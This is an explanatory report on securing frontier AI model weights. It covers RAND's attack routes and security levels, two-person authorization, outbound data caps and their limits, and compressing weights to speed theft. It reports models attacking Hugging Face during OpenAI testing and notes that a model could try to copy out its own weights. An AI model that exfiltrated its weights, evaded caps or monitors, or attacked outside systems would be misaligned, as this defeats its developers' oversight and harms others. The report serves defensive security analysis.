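# Could One Security Measure Work for Every Frontier AI Lab?

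## What model security covers, and what a single measure would have to do

Model security is the practice of keeping an AI model under its maker's control by preventing theft of the model, misuse by outsiders, and unauthorized actions by the model itself. It mainly concerns frontier labs, the companies that develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

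Each lab largely decides for itself how to protect its models. To work for every lab, a single measure would have to be simple enough for all of them to adopt and make all of their models much more secure. Specialists who have studied model theft tend to say that no such measure could be complete, but their reasons leave more room for a partial solution than they first seem to.

### Theft, misuse and unauthorized actions

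A trained model is stored as a very large file of learned numbers, called weights. Whoever has the weights can run the model without its maker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organization RAND (2024), cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and pays less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) the model processes. The study counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. It bases that count on press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

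A criminal can misuse a model without breaking into the lab that made it, for example by asking a public chatbot to write code for getting into a company's network. Labs train their models to refuse such requests, but users look for jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model give the help anyway. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, a model that turns down a direct request may comply once the user rewords it, splits it into harmless-looking steps or embeds it in another context. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, malicious actors and groups associated with states are using AI tools in cyber operations.

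Unauthorized action by the model is the newest of the three problems. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced an attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

A defence against one of these problems often does nothing about another. Guards at a data centre, for example, do not stop a customer from using a jailbreak. But theft also undoes the defences against misuse. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, explained that a lab cannot monitor a thief who runs the model on private machines the way it can monitor its customers' requests, and that the thief can train the model further to remove its refusals.

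The line between theft and misuse is also blurry. In distillation, a company trains its own model on answers from someone else's model, which it can collect through ordinary access. Senior American officials called this "stealing" when Chinese companies did it with Claude and ChatGPT, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* (July 2026). RAND lists distillation as a way to steal a model, although the weights never leave the lab and the copy gains only some of the original's abilities.

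### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND's study covers only the theft of model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six security specialists from government, and compiled 38 attack routes in nine categories. It included a route if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on the route thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

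Four of the categories are conventional hacking: running unauthorized code on the lab's machines, taking over employees' credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as planting flaws in machine-learning software or reconstructing a model from its answers. The remaining categories include tapping a lab's communications, reading the signals its hardware gives off, compromising its suppliers, entering its buildings, and bribing, blackmailing or planting employees. The attacks on the list range from using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into, to an armed break-in or a military takeover.

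The experts then scored how feasible each route is, on a scale from 1 to 5, for five classes of attacker. RAND placed each defence at the lowest level where some attacker could plausibly use the route that the defence blocks, and adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts. This produced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel about protecting a lab's methods, reprint the definitions:

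| Level | Attacker that the lab should withstand | Resources behind one operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far smaller means but real access |
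| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus the resources of a state |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access and infrastructure developed over decades |

The definitions are more cautious at the higher levels. A system at SL4 can "likely" thwart most operations in its class, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed considerably about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 defences were sufficient against any attacker, and others thought no system would ever be much of an obstacle to the top state operations.

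Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it, so a lab at SL3 has dozens in place. The experts found it easier to agree on which controls belong at each level than on which contribute most to security. This is a problem for anyone looking for one decisive measure, because these experts would be expected to know which it is.

The count of 38 probably understates the number of routes attackers could use against labs. RAND assumed that attackers have routes that security experts do not know about. It also left out anything unlikely to lead to stolen weights, including most prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it reads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes to a lab's methods. Most are also on RAND's list, but the additions include former employees and people who read over a researcher's shoulder. A training technique, unlike a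 file of weights, can leak in a short conversation.

### The argument that no universal fix exists

Routes in different categories often lead to the weights independently. RAND argued that making a lab's software very hard to attack does not make up for gaps in its physical security or staff vetting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw the same conclusion about a lab's methods, which no single measure fully protects because separate routes can each lead to a compromise.

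Closing an attacker's best route lowers the chance of a successful attack only by the gap between that route and the next best one. Suppose an attacker can either bribe an employee, which would work 40% of the time, or exploit a flaw in the lab's software, which would work 35% of the time. (The percentages from here on are illustrative, except where a source is named.) The attacker picks bribery. If the lab makes bribery impossible, the attacker turns to the software and still succeeds 35% of the time, so removing the lab's worst weakness reduces the risk by only five percentage points.

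The same reasoning applies between labs. A thief who wants a frontier model and does not much care whose will target the lab that is easiest to rob. If one lab cuts its risk from 40% to 10% while a comparable lab stays at 35%, the thief's chance of success hardly changes. This is the best reason to want a measure that every lab adopts, although the same reasoning implies that no single measure will be enough.

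The five-point figure depends on an attacker who knows the odds and gets one attempt. An attacker who can try both routes, with independent chances, succeeds 61% of the time, and abolishing bribery cuts that to 35%, a drop of 26 points. But the benefit shrinks as the number of routes grows. With one route at 40% and nine at 35%, an attacker who tries them all succeeds 98.8% of the time, and closing the best route only lowers that to 97.9%.

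Nevo made a similar argument about people instead of technical flaws. If 50 employees can read the weights, and a lab is 98% sure that each one won't leak them, the chance that none leaks is a little over a third. He treated the employees as independent, and he doubted that the head of any lab could be that sure of 50 people.

Much of this argument does not apply to a control that affects several routes. Suppose that a measure halves the attacker's chances with both bribery and the software flaw. The chance of success by the best available route falls from 40% to 20%, which is four times the gain from eliminating bribery alone. RAND observed, for example, that steps against disloyal employees also hinder outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices. Most ways of stealing weights also end with a large file leaving the lab's systems, however the thief gets in. The argument therefore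 rules out a complete fix and counts against any measure that blocks only one route, but it does not show that a well-placed single measure would achieve little.

### Why defenders use layers, and how layers fail together

When an attacker has many possible routes, defenders usually put several controls in the way. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically take the same approach to misuse, combining several safeguards as complementary layers rather than relying on any one of them.

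Suppose three layers of security each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently. An attack has to get past all three, so only 10% of 10% of 10%, or 0.1%, succeed. A single layer that stops 99% of attacks lets through 1%, ten times as many. The three weaker layers are also often easier to build.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers really are independent. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several defences, or several labs, at once. It might be a stolen administrator's account that can switch off every control, or a flaw in a piece of software on which they all run. Add to the example a 5% chance that some such cause disables all three layers. The share of attacks that gets through is now

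5% + (95% × 0.1%) ≈ 5.1%.

That is about fifty times the earlier figure and five times that of the single strong layer, assuming that layer has no such hidden weakness of its own. Improving the three layers would barely help. If each stopped 99% of attacks instead of 90%, the total would still be about 5%, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared fault. In this example, three layers beat the single one only if the shared fault is rarer than about 0.9%.

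RAND calls for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number rises because stronger attackers hold more zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker has not yet discovered or fixed, and can expect to defeat some layers outright. To count as independent, a layer should remain secure even if attackers have completely undermined all the others, so two controls that rely on the same login system count as one. Testers attack each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

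Separate organizations can also share a common cause of failure. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers whom investigators linked to Russian intelligence added a hidden entry point to the updates of a widely used software product. In Nevo's account, 18,000 organizations installed the altered updates. The attackers then chose more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and the security firm FireEye, and had about 14 months before anyone caught them. Many of these victims had strong defences of their own, but they were all exposed through the same supplier.

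A thief can target the lab with the weakest security, which gives all labs a reason to adopt the same protection. But if they all buy it from one vendor, a flaw in that product exposes every lab at once. A shared rule that each lab implements separately avoids the worst of that risk, though it duplicates some work.

### What to ask of a candidate

A single measure is one technical or organizational control that fits in a sentence, such as requiring two people to approve any change to the code that guards the weights. SL3 is a standard, a bundle of dozens of controls ranging from background checks to sweeps of the building for hidden devices, so "reach SL3" is not a single measure even though it fits in a sentence. A baseline is the minimum set of practices that every lab commits to or has to meet by law, and it can contain one measure or a whole standard. A standard can cover many more routes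 of attack than any of its parts, but it takes longer to put in place, and outsiders have a harder time telling whether a lab has really met it.

How far a measure could serve all frontier labs depends on which attacks it stops, how it fails, whether every lab can apply it, and what a lab would lose by adopting it alone.

Judging which attacks a measure stops requires considering theft, misuse and the model's own actions separately, then asking how many of the attacker's better routes the measure affects. A control that works perfectly can still add very little security if it closes only one of many routes that are about equally good for the attacker.

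How a measure fails matters as much as how often, because some failures raise an alarm while others leave a lab believing it is safe. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing controls both individually and together, since parts that work in isolation can have weaknesses in combination. Testing one layer will not reveal the kind of shared fault that defeats three layers at once.

Frontier AI labs differ enough that a measure that suits one may be useless to another. Some publish their weights for anyone to download, and RAND pointed out that once a lab does this, guarding its own copies of that model has no value. Others keep their weights and sell access, often on a cloud provider's computers, where they do not control the building or all of the hardware. RAND also warned that labs will have a much harder time protecting their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history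 of operating against organizations based there.

Security measures can burden a lab beyond the price of equipment. Among the measures that RAND listed for SL4 and SL5, the experts argued most about those that would slow down work, restrict collaboration or change a lab's culture, and their estimates of both the drawbacks and the benefits varied widely. A lab that adopts such a measure alone bears the full burden of slower research, while a thief who is content with any frontier model can still steal one from a competitor.

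## Requiring a second person's approval for access

In July 2023, Anthropic proposed that the whole industry adopt multi-party authorization, a rule that nobody can reach the systems behind a frontier model without time-limited approval from a second person. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) compares the rule to a vault that opens only when two people use two keys, and points to similar checks in manufacturing, food production and finance.

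Anthropic wanted the rule to cover every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. It claimed that even new labs without large resources could implement it, and suggested that governments require it of the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from. It also said the rule works properly only when combined with a wide range of other security practices.

Anthropic itself was still implementing the rule in 2023. Anthropic's transparency page, last updated in July 2026, states that two-party controls protect its models, together with checks on each user's access and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). The company's more recent *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that the rule had exceptions. It describes a security drive that began in April 2026 and lists among the results fewer accounts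 with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that lasts until someone removes it, and the 2023 design was supposed to abolish it. Some Anthropic accounts still had such access nearly three years after the company proposed that design, and Anthropic has not said how many remain.

### How one request works

Suppose a researcher needs to open a stored copy of the weights to find out why a training run went wrong. Her account normally can't open that file, because no one has permanent access. She submits a request that names the system and gives a work reason. A coworker approves the request, refuses it or asks her for more detail. If the coworker approves it, her account can open the file for a fixed period, say two hours, and then loses access automatically.

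A log should then show who asked, why, who approved and what the researcher did with the access. Anthropic's short description from 2023 does not mention a log, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices recommends that labs record what their staff do and look for unusual behaviour. Such records help only if someone examines them. Anthropic's safety goals, updated in October 2026, are to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems.

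### What it stops

A thief who has stolen one employee's password can normally do whatever that employee can do. Under multi-party authorization, the stolen account alone opens nothing of value. The thief also has to invent a plausible reason for access and send it to a real colleague, who may well ask the employee about it in person. A second stolen account could supply the approval, so labs also need sign-in credentials that a fake login page cannot capture, which the Forum recommends in the same brief.

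The rule also makes leaks by dishonest employees less likely. In Nevo's example of 50 employees, each with a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 64%. If a leak takes two dishonest people and requesters can choose their approvers, the chance falls to 26%, because that is how likely it is that at least two of the 50 are dishonest. If the system instead assigns each request to a random colleague, and each dishonest employee tries once, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 2%. A lab that lets people pick their own approver therefore loses a good part of the benefit.

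These figures assume that an honest colleague always recognizes a theft. If honest colleagues approve one bad request in ten, the 2% becomes 11%, and if they approve half, it becomes 40%. The higher figures are plausible because an approver who sees dozens of routine requests a day will stop reading them closely. More importantly, a dishonest researcher doesn't have to lie. She can wait until her job requires access to the weights, get approval for a legitimate reason, and copy the file during her two hours. The approver judges the reason for the access and has no control over what happens afterwards.

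The measure still protects a fair amount against theft, because it makes stolen credentials and bribery harder to use. It probably helps most against outsiders who pose as staff, since they don't know which requests would look normal.

### What it leaves open

Software has to enforce the rule, so anyone who controls that software can grant access without a second person's approval. An attacker might exploit a flaw in the approval system or take over an administrator's account. Either would be a common-cause failure and could well raise no alarm. The obvious remedy is to require a second person's approval for changes to the approval system too. This would prevent a dishonest administrator from changing it alone, but it wouldn't protect against a flaw in the code.

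Many accounts that need the weights do not belong to people. The servers that answer customers' requests have to hold the weights all day, and no coworker can approve each use. An attacker who takes over the software on those servers can reach the weights without asking anyone for approval. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, make it even harder to require approval. By April 2026, Anthropic's use of agents had grown to a scale that traditional access controls were not designed for.

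A break-in at Anthropic in October 2026 shows how an attacker can use software instead of an employee. Cathedral, an AI startup in the company's bug bounty programme, tried for several days to get in by hand and failed. It then deployed AI agents, which got in through third-party business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents read Slack messages and salary information. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached source code or weights. Separate protection for the weights may explain why they were not reached, although Anthropic did not specifically credit two-party control in its statement.

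The rule does not cover misuse through a lab's public service. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and it believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025) reports that the attackers told the model they worked for legitimate security firms and gave it the operation in small, innocent-looking pieces. They did not need the weights or an employee's account. A lab could not require a second approval for every customer request and still offer a public service.

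### The Mythos Preview case

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It offered the model to Apple, Microsoft and other large companies, along with about 40 other organizations, so that they could fix their own systems first. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported, based on documents and one unnamed person, that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement.

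One of the unauthorized users worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group combined this person's credentials with information from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, hackers had entered Mercor through a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM, and the stolen material revealed how Anthropic named its earlier models, which let the group guess where Mythos was. The users reportedly kept to simple tasks such as building websites so that Anthropic would not notice them.

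Anthropic told CBS News that it was looking into the report and had found no breach beyond a vendor's environment (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). It later disclosed what was probably the same incident in its August 2026 Risk Report, summarized in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The route stayed open for several weeks, and it gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and no one took any model weights.

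A second approval for access to the weights would have made no difference, because the outsiders used the model on Anthropic's own service, much as a customer would. But the 2023 proposal also covered hosting and deployment. Suppose Anthropic had required a separate approval before any contractor could use an unreleased model. If the press reports are right, the contractor's credentials would not have worked on Mythos without that approval, so the group could not have used the model even after guessing its location.

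A simpler control would have had the same effect without a second person. The server could have checked each account against a list of the models that account was allowed to use. A second person's approval would probably have stopped the outsiders only in the version of events that the press reported. If Anthropic's version is more accurate, approval might have failed, because the flaw gave the contractors a key that worked anyway. Approval also would not have helped much if the contractor had a legitimate reason to test Mythos, got approval and then let friends use the account.

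The number of people with access was a larger problem. In an interview for Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at the chosen companies could probably use Mythos and considered a leak nearly inevitable. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through the company's human feedback platforms. Outside vendors vetted them, many of them poorly, and Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at a vendor. If the approver came through the same hiring process, the second approval would give much less protection.

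### Which labs do it, and what it costs

The Frontier Model Forum based its brief on what its member companies had published and on discussions with their security experts. The brief lists seven basic principles, including giving each user the minimum necessary access, dividing networks into separate zones, and "quorum-based access", which requires two or more administrators to cooperate on security-critical tasks. It lists quorum-based access again among the steps against insider threats. The rest of the brief covers many other measures, including encryption, simulated attacks and recovery plans.

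The brief is good evidence that security staff across the industry consider the idea ordinary practice. It is weaker evidence of adoption, because the Forum does not say which members follow the principle and warns that its recommendations may not suit every firm. The Forum's version is also narrower than Anthropic's. A lab could require two administrators to change its security settings and still let one researcher open the weights alone. Even a lab with an explicit commitment like Anthropic's can have accounts with standing access, so outsiders would need an audit to know how far the rule extends.

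Anthropic gave no evidence for its claim that small labs can manage this rule, but the claim is plausible because the rule requires no special hardware and large technology companies already use it widely. Small labs may have more trouble finding a suitable approver than setting up the technology, since in a team of five the only one available may be asleep or a close friend who would never refuse. At a lab that publishes its weights, the rule can still protect a model from tampering during training. Labs that rent computers also need their cloud provider to follow the rule, which is presumably why Anthropic wanted governments to impose it on both labs and cloud providers.

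How much time researchers lose depends mainly on how often they need approval. If each of 50 researchers makes two requests a day, and each request takes ten minutes of the requester's time and two of the approver's, the lab loses 20 hours a day, or 5% of their working time. At one request a week, the loss is 0.5%. A lab can reduce the number of requests by building tools that let people run experiments on a model without being able to copy it. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that security can interfere with productivity and argued that there are creative ways to limit the damage, but it did not describe them or publish measurements of the lost productivity.

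Anthropic's 2026 security drive gives a rough idea of how much effort it takes to do much more. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new features until teams met their targets. Most teams had met them by early summer. The drive also included blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters by default and replacing old infrastructure, so removing standing access can account for only part of the work.

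Multi-party authorization is therefore probably among the cheapest of the candidates, and a lab has reasons to adopt it even if its competitors do not. It catches honest mistakes as well as thefts, for instance when an engineer is about to delete the wrong file. It also protects secrets that a thief could not get from a competitor, such as the lab's training methods and its customers' data.

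## Limiting how much data can leave the building

An outbound data limit caps how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights in a given time, however a thief got in. It covers the stage of a theft after a colleague has approved a request for the weights, when that colleague usually can't see where the file goes.

Limiting outgoing data works because a lab's most valuable file, its model weights, is also one of its largest. In February 2026, Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte" (a terabyte, or TB, is a trillion bytes). Most of what researchers legitimately send out of a computing cluster, such as commands, charts and test results, is tiny by comparison. A low cap can therefore greatly slow a thief while staff barely notice it.

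### How long a theft would take

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the individual learned numbers, and each takes up one byte. The weights then fill 1 TB, or a million megabytes (MB). If the cap is 1 MB per second, a thief needs

1,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

A 1 TB file takes 11.6 days to transfer out of the building at 1 MB per second, and about 28 hours at 10 MB per second. If a thief first compresses the file to a quarter of its size, the transfer at 1 MB per second takes only 2.9 days.

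The delay helps only if someone notices the theft before it finishes. If the lab has a 5% chance each day of spotting the intruder, it has a 45% chance of doing so within 11.6 days but only a 6% chance within 28 hours. A patient attacker could still succeed. The SolarWinds hackers went unnoticed for about 14 months, long enough to take 37 TB at 1 MB per second. To make the theft of 1 TB take 14 months, a lab would have to lower the cap to about 27 kilobytes (KB) per second.

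### What Anthropic has built

Anthropic introduced its limit on outbound data in May 2025 as part of ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of protections for models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. ASL-3 added more than 100 security controls, many of them familiar from other security-conscious organizations. Anthropic described the outbound limit as more unusual and experimental, and called its first version "preliminary".

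The limit restricts the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights, and unusually heavy traffic can set off an automatic block. A thief therefore has to move the weights slowly or risk an alarm. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that it would be very hard to get the weights out undetected, even for a thief who had taken over much of the company's other systems. It has not published the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. The company had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems before it could restrict the flow, and that knowledge was an early benefit.

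Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report listed the limit first among ten notable controls that protect the weights. Another control on the list prevents anyone from writing the weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. That closes a possible way around the limit, because a copy from one cloud account to another might never cross the restricted connection. The limit was still on the list in August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. The public therefore can't tell whether the limit has gaps the company knows about.

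*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how AI companies protect their internal models, says that Anthropic limits outgoing data in the network, whereas SL4 requires a limit in hardware. SL4 is the RAND security level meant to withstand leading state-backed groups. A network limit is a setting in the systems that direct traffic. Someone who takes over an administrator's account may be able to raise it or add an exception, and the change could pass for routine maintenance. A hardware limit is built into the equipment. For example, the only cable out of a cluster might connect to a device that can't transmit faster than a fixed rate. A remote hacker can't raise that rate, but neither can an engineer who has a good reason to send a large file.

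Labs have good reasons to send large files, such as moving weights from the cluster that trained a model to the data centres that serve it, or keeping backups. Each of these transfers needs an exception to the cap, and a thief can try to exploit that exception. In 2025, Anthropic said it still had to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them. Requiring a second person to approve large transfers of weights would help, because these transfers are rare enough for that person to check each one properly.

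### Why a popular service needs a different cap

A cap on outgoing data that protects a research cluster would make a popular chatbot unusable. Suppose a service sends its customers a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each. Its legitimate traffic would be 4 TB a day, or about 46 MB per second, and a cap of 1 MB per second would block 98% of it.

A cap of 46 MB per second would leave enough bandwidth for customers' traffic, but a thief using all of it could send out a 1 TB model in six hours. That would cut off every customer, and the lab would notice immediately. A thief using only 1% of the bandwidth would need 25 days, but the lab might mistake the extra traffic for normal variation.

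A lab can improve on this by giving each server its own cap. If 1,000 servers share the traffic equally, each needs only about 46 KB per second, and a thief who controls one server would need about 250 days to send out 1 TB. A thief who controls 100 servers would need only two and a half days. Servers running the same software probably have the same flaws, so a thief who can break into one may be able to break into many.

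Pictures, sound and video make it much harder to limit outgoing data. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a customer who generates ten pages of text a day receives about 30 KB, and that one who also gets an image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video receives more than a gigabyte, nearly 40,000 times as much. The paper suggests keeping the language model's weights on servers that send out only the model's own output, and using other machines to produce the finished media and deliver it to customers. The connection out of the servers holding the weights can then stay low-bandwidth.

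They also support Greenblatt's (2024) proposal to limit each server's outgoing data to the minimum its customers need, and to compress the model's answers before they leave. If compression shrank the answers to a quarter of their size, the service in the example could run on 1 TB a day, and a thief using the full connection would need a day instead of six hours.

### Compression, and what defenders propose

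A thief can also compress the weights so that there is less data to move. Labs commonly compress their own models two- or fourfold to run them more cheaply, so the fourfold figure above is ordinary. In January 2026, Brown and colleagues reported that a thief could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. They estimated that this could shorten a theft from months to days.

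The table applies their range to the 1 TB model, with a cap of 1 MB per second and the same 5% daily chance of detection:

| Compression | Data to send | Time to leave | Chance that the lab notices in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 45% |
| 4 times | 250 GB | 2.9 days | 14% |
| 16 times | 62.5 GB | 17 hours | 4% |
| 100 times | 10 GB | 2.8 hours | 0.6% |

If these compression rates hold for frontier models, a cap that looks strict gives a lab very little time. But Brown and colleagues ran their main tests on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, and did not fully evaluate a model at the top of the range. They saw signs that larger models compress more easily, which would make a cap less effective, but nobody has publicly shown this for a frontier model.

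A lab can counter compression directly by lowering the cap. If an attacker compresses the data sixteenfold, the lab would have to cut the cap from 1 MB to about 63 KB per second for the theft to still take 11.6 days. That may be tolerable for a research cluster with few legitimate transfers, but a public service can't set its cap below what its customers need.

Brown and colleagues also tested three changes to the weights themselves. Training a model to be harder to compress raised the cost of compression by only 3–10%. They also rearranged the weights at intervals so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, but an attacker could largely undo this. They had the most success with a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. It takes a fraction of a second to add and survived ordinary further training, although they did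 not test it against someone trying to remove it. The watermark does not prevent theft, but it can help a lab trace a stolen model and find the hole in its defences.

Other proposals address thieves who hide stolen data in the answers a model sends to customers. A cap does not catch this, since the amount of traffic looks normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that a separate server recheck a random sample of answers to see whether the model would have produced them. Checking an answer takes much less computing than writing it, so the lab can do this without slowing the service much. The method detects hidden data but does not block it, and the paper presents it as one part of a larger defence.

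False alarms are a problem for a service that sends millions of answers a day. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a way to check after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level the lab chooses in advance. In tests on four models, the method quickly caught simulated attackers who did not know the random numbers the model uses to pick its words. Some attackers who knew them and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token went undetected for all 250 answers in the test.

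At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a model would be very slow. A service that sends out a trillion tokens a day would leak 3.75 GB a day, so 1 TB would take about 267 days, and only if the thief received every customer's answers. A thief who received 1% of them would need 73 years. Compression would shorten both times, but on a busy service, answer checking still seems to be a good complement to a cap. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. It has not published how often the prototype catches tampering.

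### Small secrets and published weights

A lab's training methods take up little data. A ten-page description of a new technique is about 30 KB as plain text and passes through a cap of 1 MB per second in about a thirtieth of a second. Checking answers doesn't solve this either, since even a very slow leak can carry out a short document. A cap designed to stop terabytes of data from leaving would probably not have prevented either of two past incidents. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

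Distillation also gets past the cap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* defines a successful distillation attack as one that involves roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement in the copying model's dangerous or sensitive skills. If each transcript is 100 KB, 10,000 of them total 1 GB, a thousandth of the size of the model in the example, and they leave as ordinary answers to customers.

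The limit does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. It would hinder a model that tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer, but it would not stop the model from attacking other organizations, which can take very little traffic. To prevent such attacks, a lab has to restrict which addresses the model can contact.

An outbound limit also has no value for a model whose weights anyone can download. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a current example. The commentary on Anthropic's August report describes it as circulating freely and, in the commentator's opinion, as capable as Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5, but gives no test results for that comparison. Some large companies also release weights as a deliberate policy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face among the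 supporters of open weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI among those who prefer to keep frontier models closed.

Once a model's weights have been downloaded, its developer has no more control over that copy than over a stolen one. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Meta model using less than $200 worth of computing. They conclude that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable models, although they accept that open weights allow private use, independent research and less dependence on a few companies. In 2024, a US government report found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights.

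No measure that protects weights can be universal while some frontier labs publish theirs. Such a lab could still use a cap before release, for instance to stop a competitor from getting the model early, but the protection ends when the lab publishes the weights. How much this matters for the other labs depends on how good the open models are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, closed models are more capable on average, so thieves still have a reason to want them. If an open model matched the best closed ones, a criminal could download it instead of stealing one.

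### The public record on theft

Bengio and colleagues wrote in the same report that, as of December 2025, there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of weight theft. This is consistent with RAND's count of one or two irretrievable leaks, because weights can leak without being stolen from the developer's systems. Someone who legitimately received a copy can post it online, and an outbound limit at the developer would not prevent that.

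None of the best-known security failures of 2026, such as the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview and Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic, involved a confirmed theft of weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also lists the early disclosure of information about Mythos Preview and the exposure of the Claude Code source, neither of which involved weights. All four incidents involved Anthropic, so they are weak evidence about other labs.

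A model could have been stolen without any public record of it. A government that stole one would have good reason to keep quiet, and a lab with poor monitoring might never find out. There is no public case of an outbound limit stopping a real thief or failing to stop one, so the argument for the measure rests on arithmetic and simulated attacks.

### What it costs, and who can use it

Anthropic has not published how much its limit slows down research. Suppose a researcher needs to send 50 GB of results to an outside partner. At 1 MB per second, the transfer would take about 14 hours and use the whole cluster's allowance during that time. The lab can grant an exception if this happens once a month, but if it happens every day, staff will press for a higher limit.

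Disconnecting a network entirely disrupts work more than limiting its outbound data. Anthropic sees outbound limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no link to the outside. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much isolation reduces productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon.

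Almost any lab that keeps its weights private should be able to set a basic network cap, because a cap needs no special hardware. A lab that rents its computers can usually restrict traffic on its own part of the cloud, but it needs the provider's help to add a hardware limit. The provider may also hold copies of the weights. In 2025, Anthropic required outside partners that run its models to have equivalent controls. Its examples included audit logs and penetration tests, but not a limit on outbound data.

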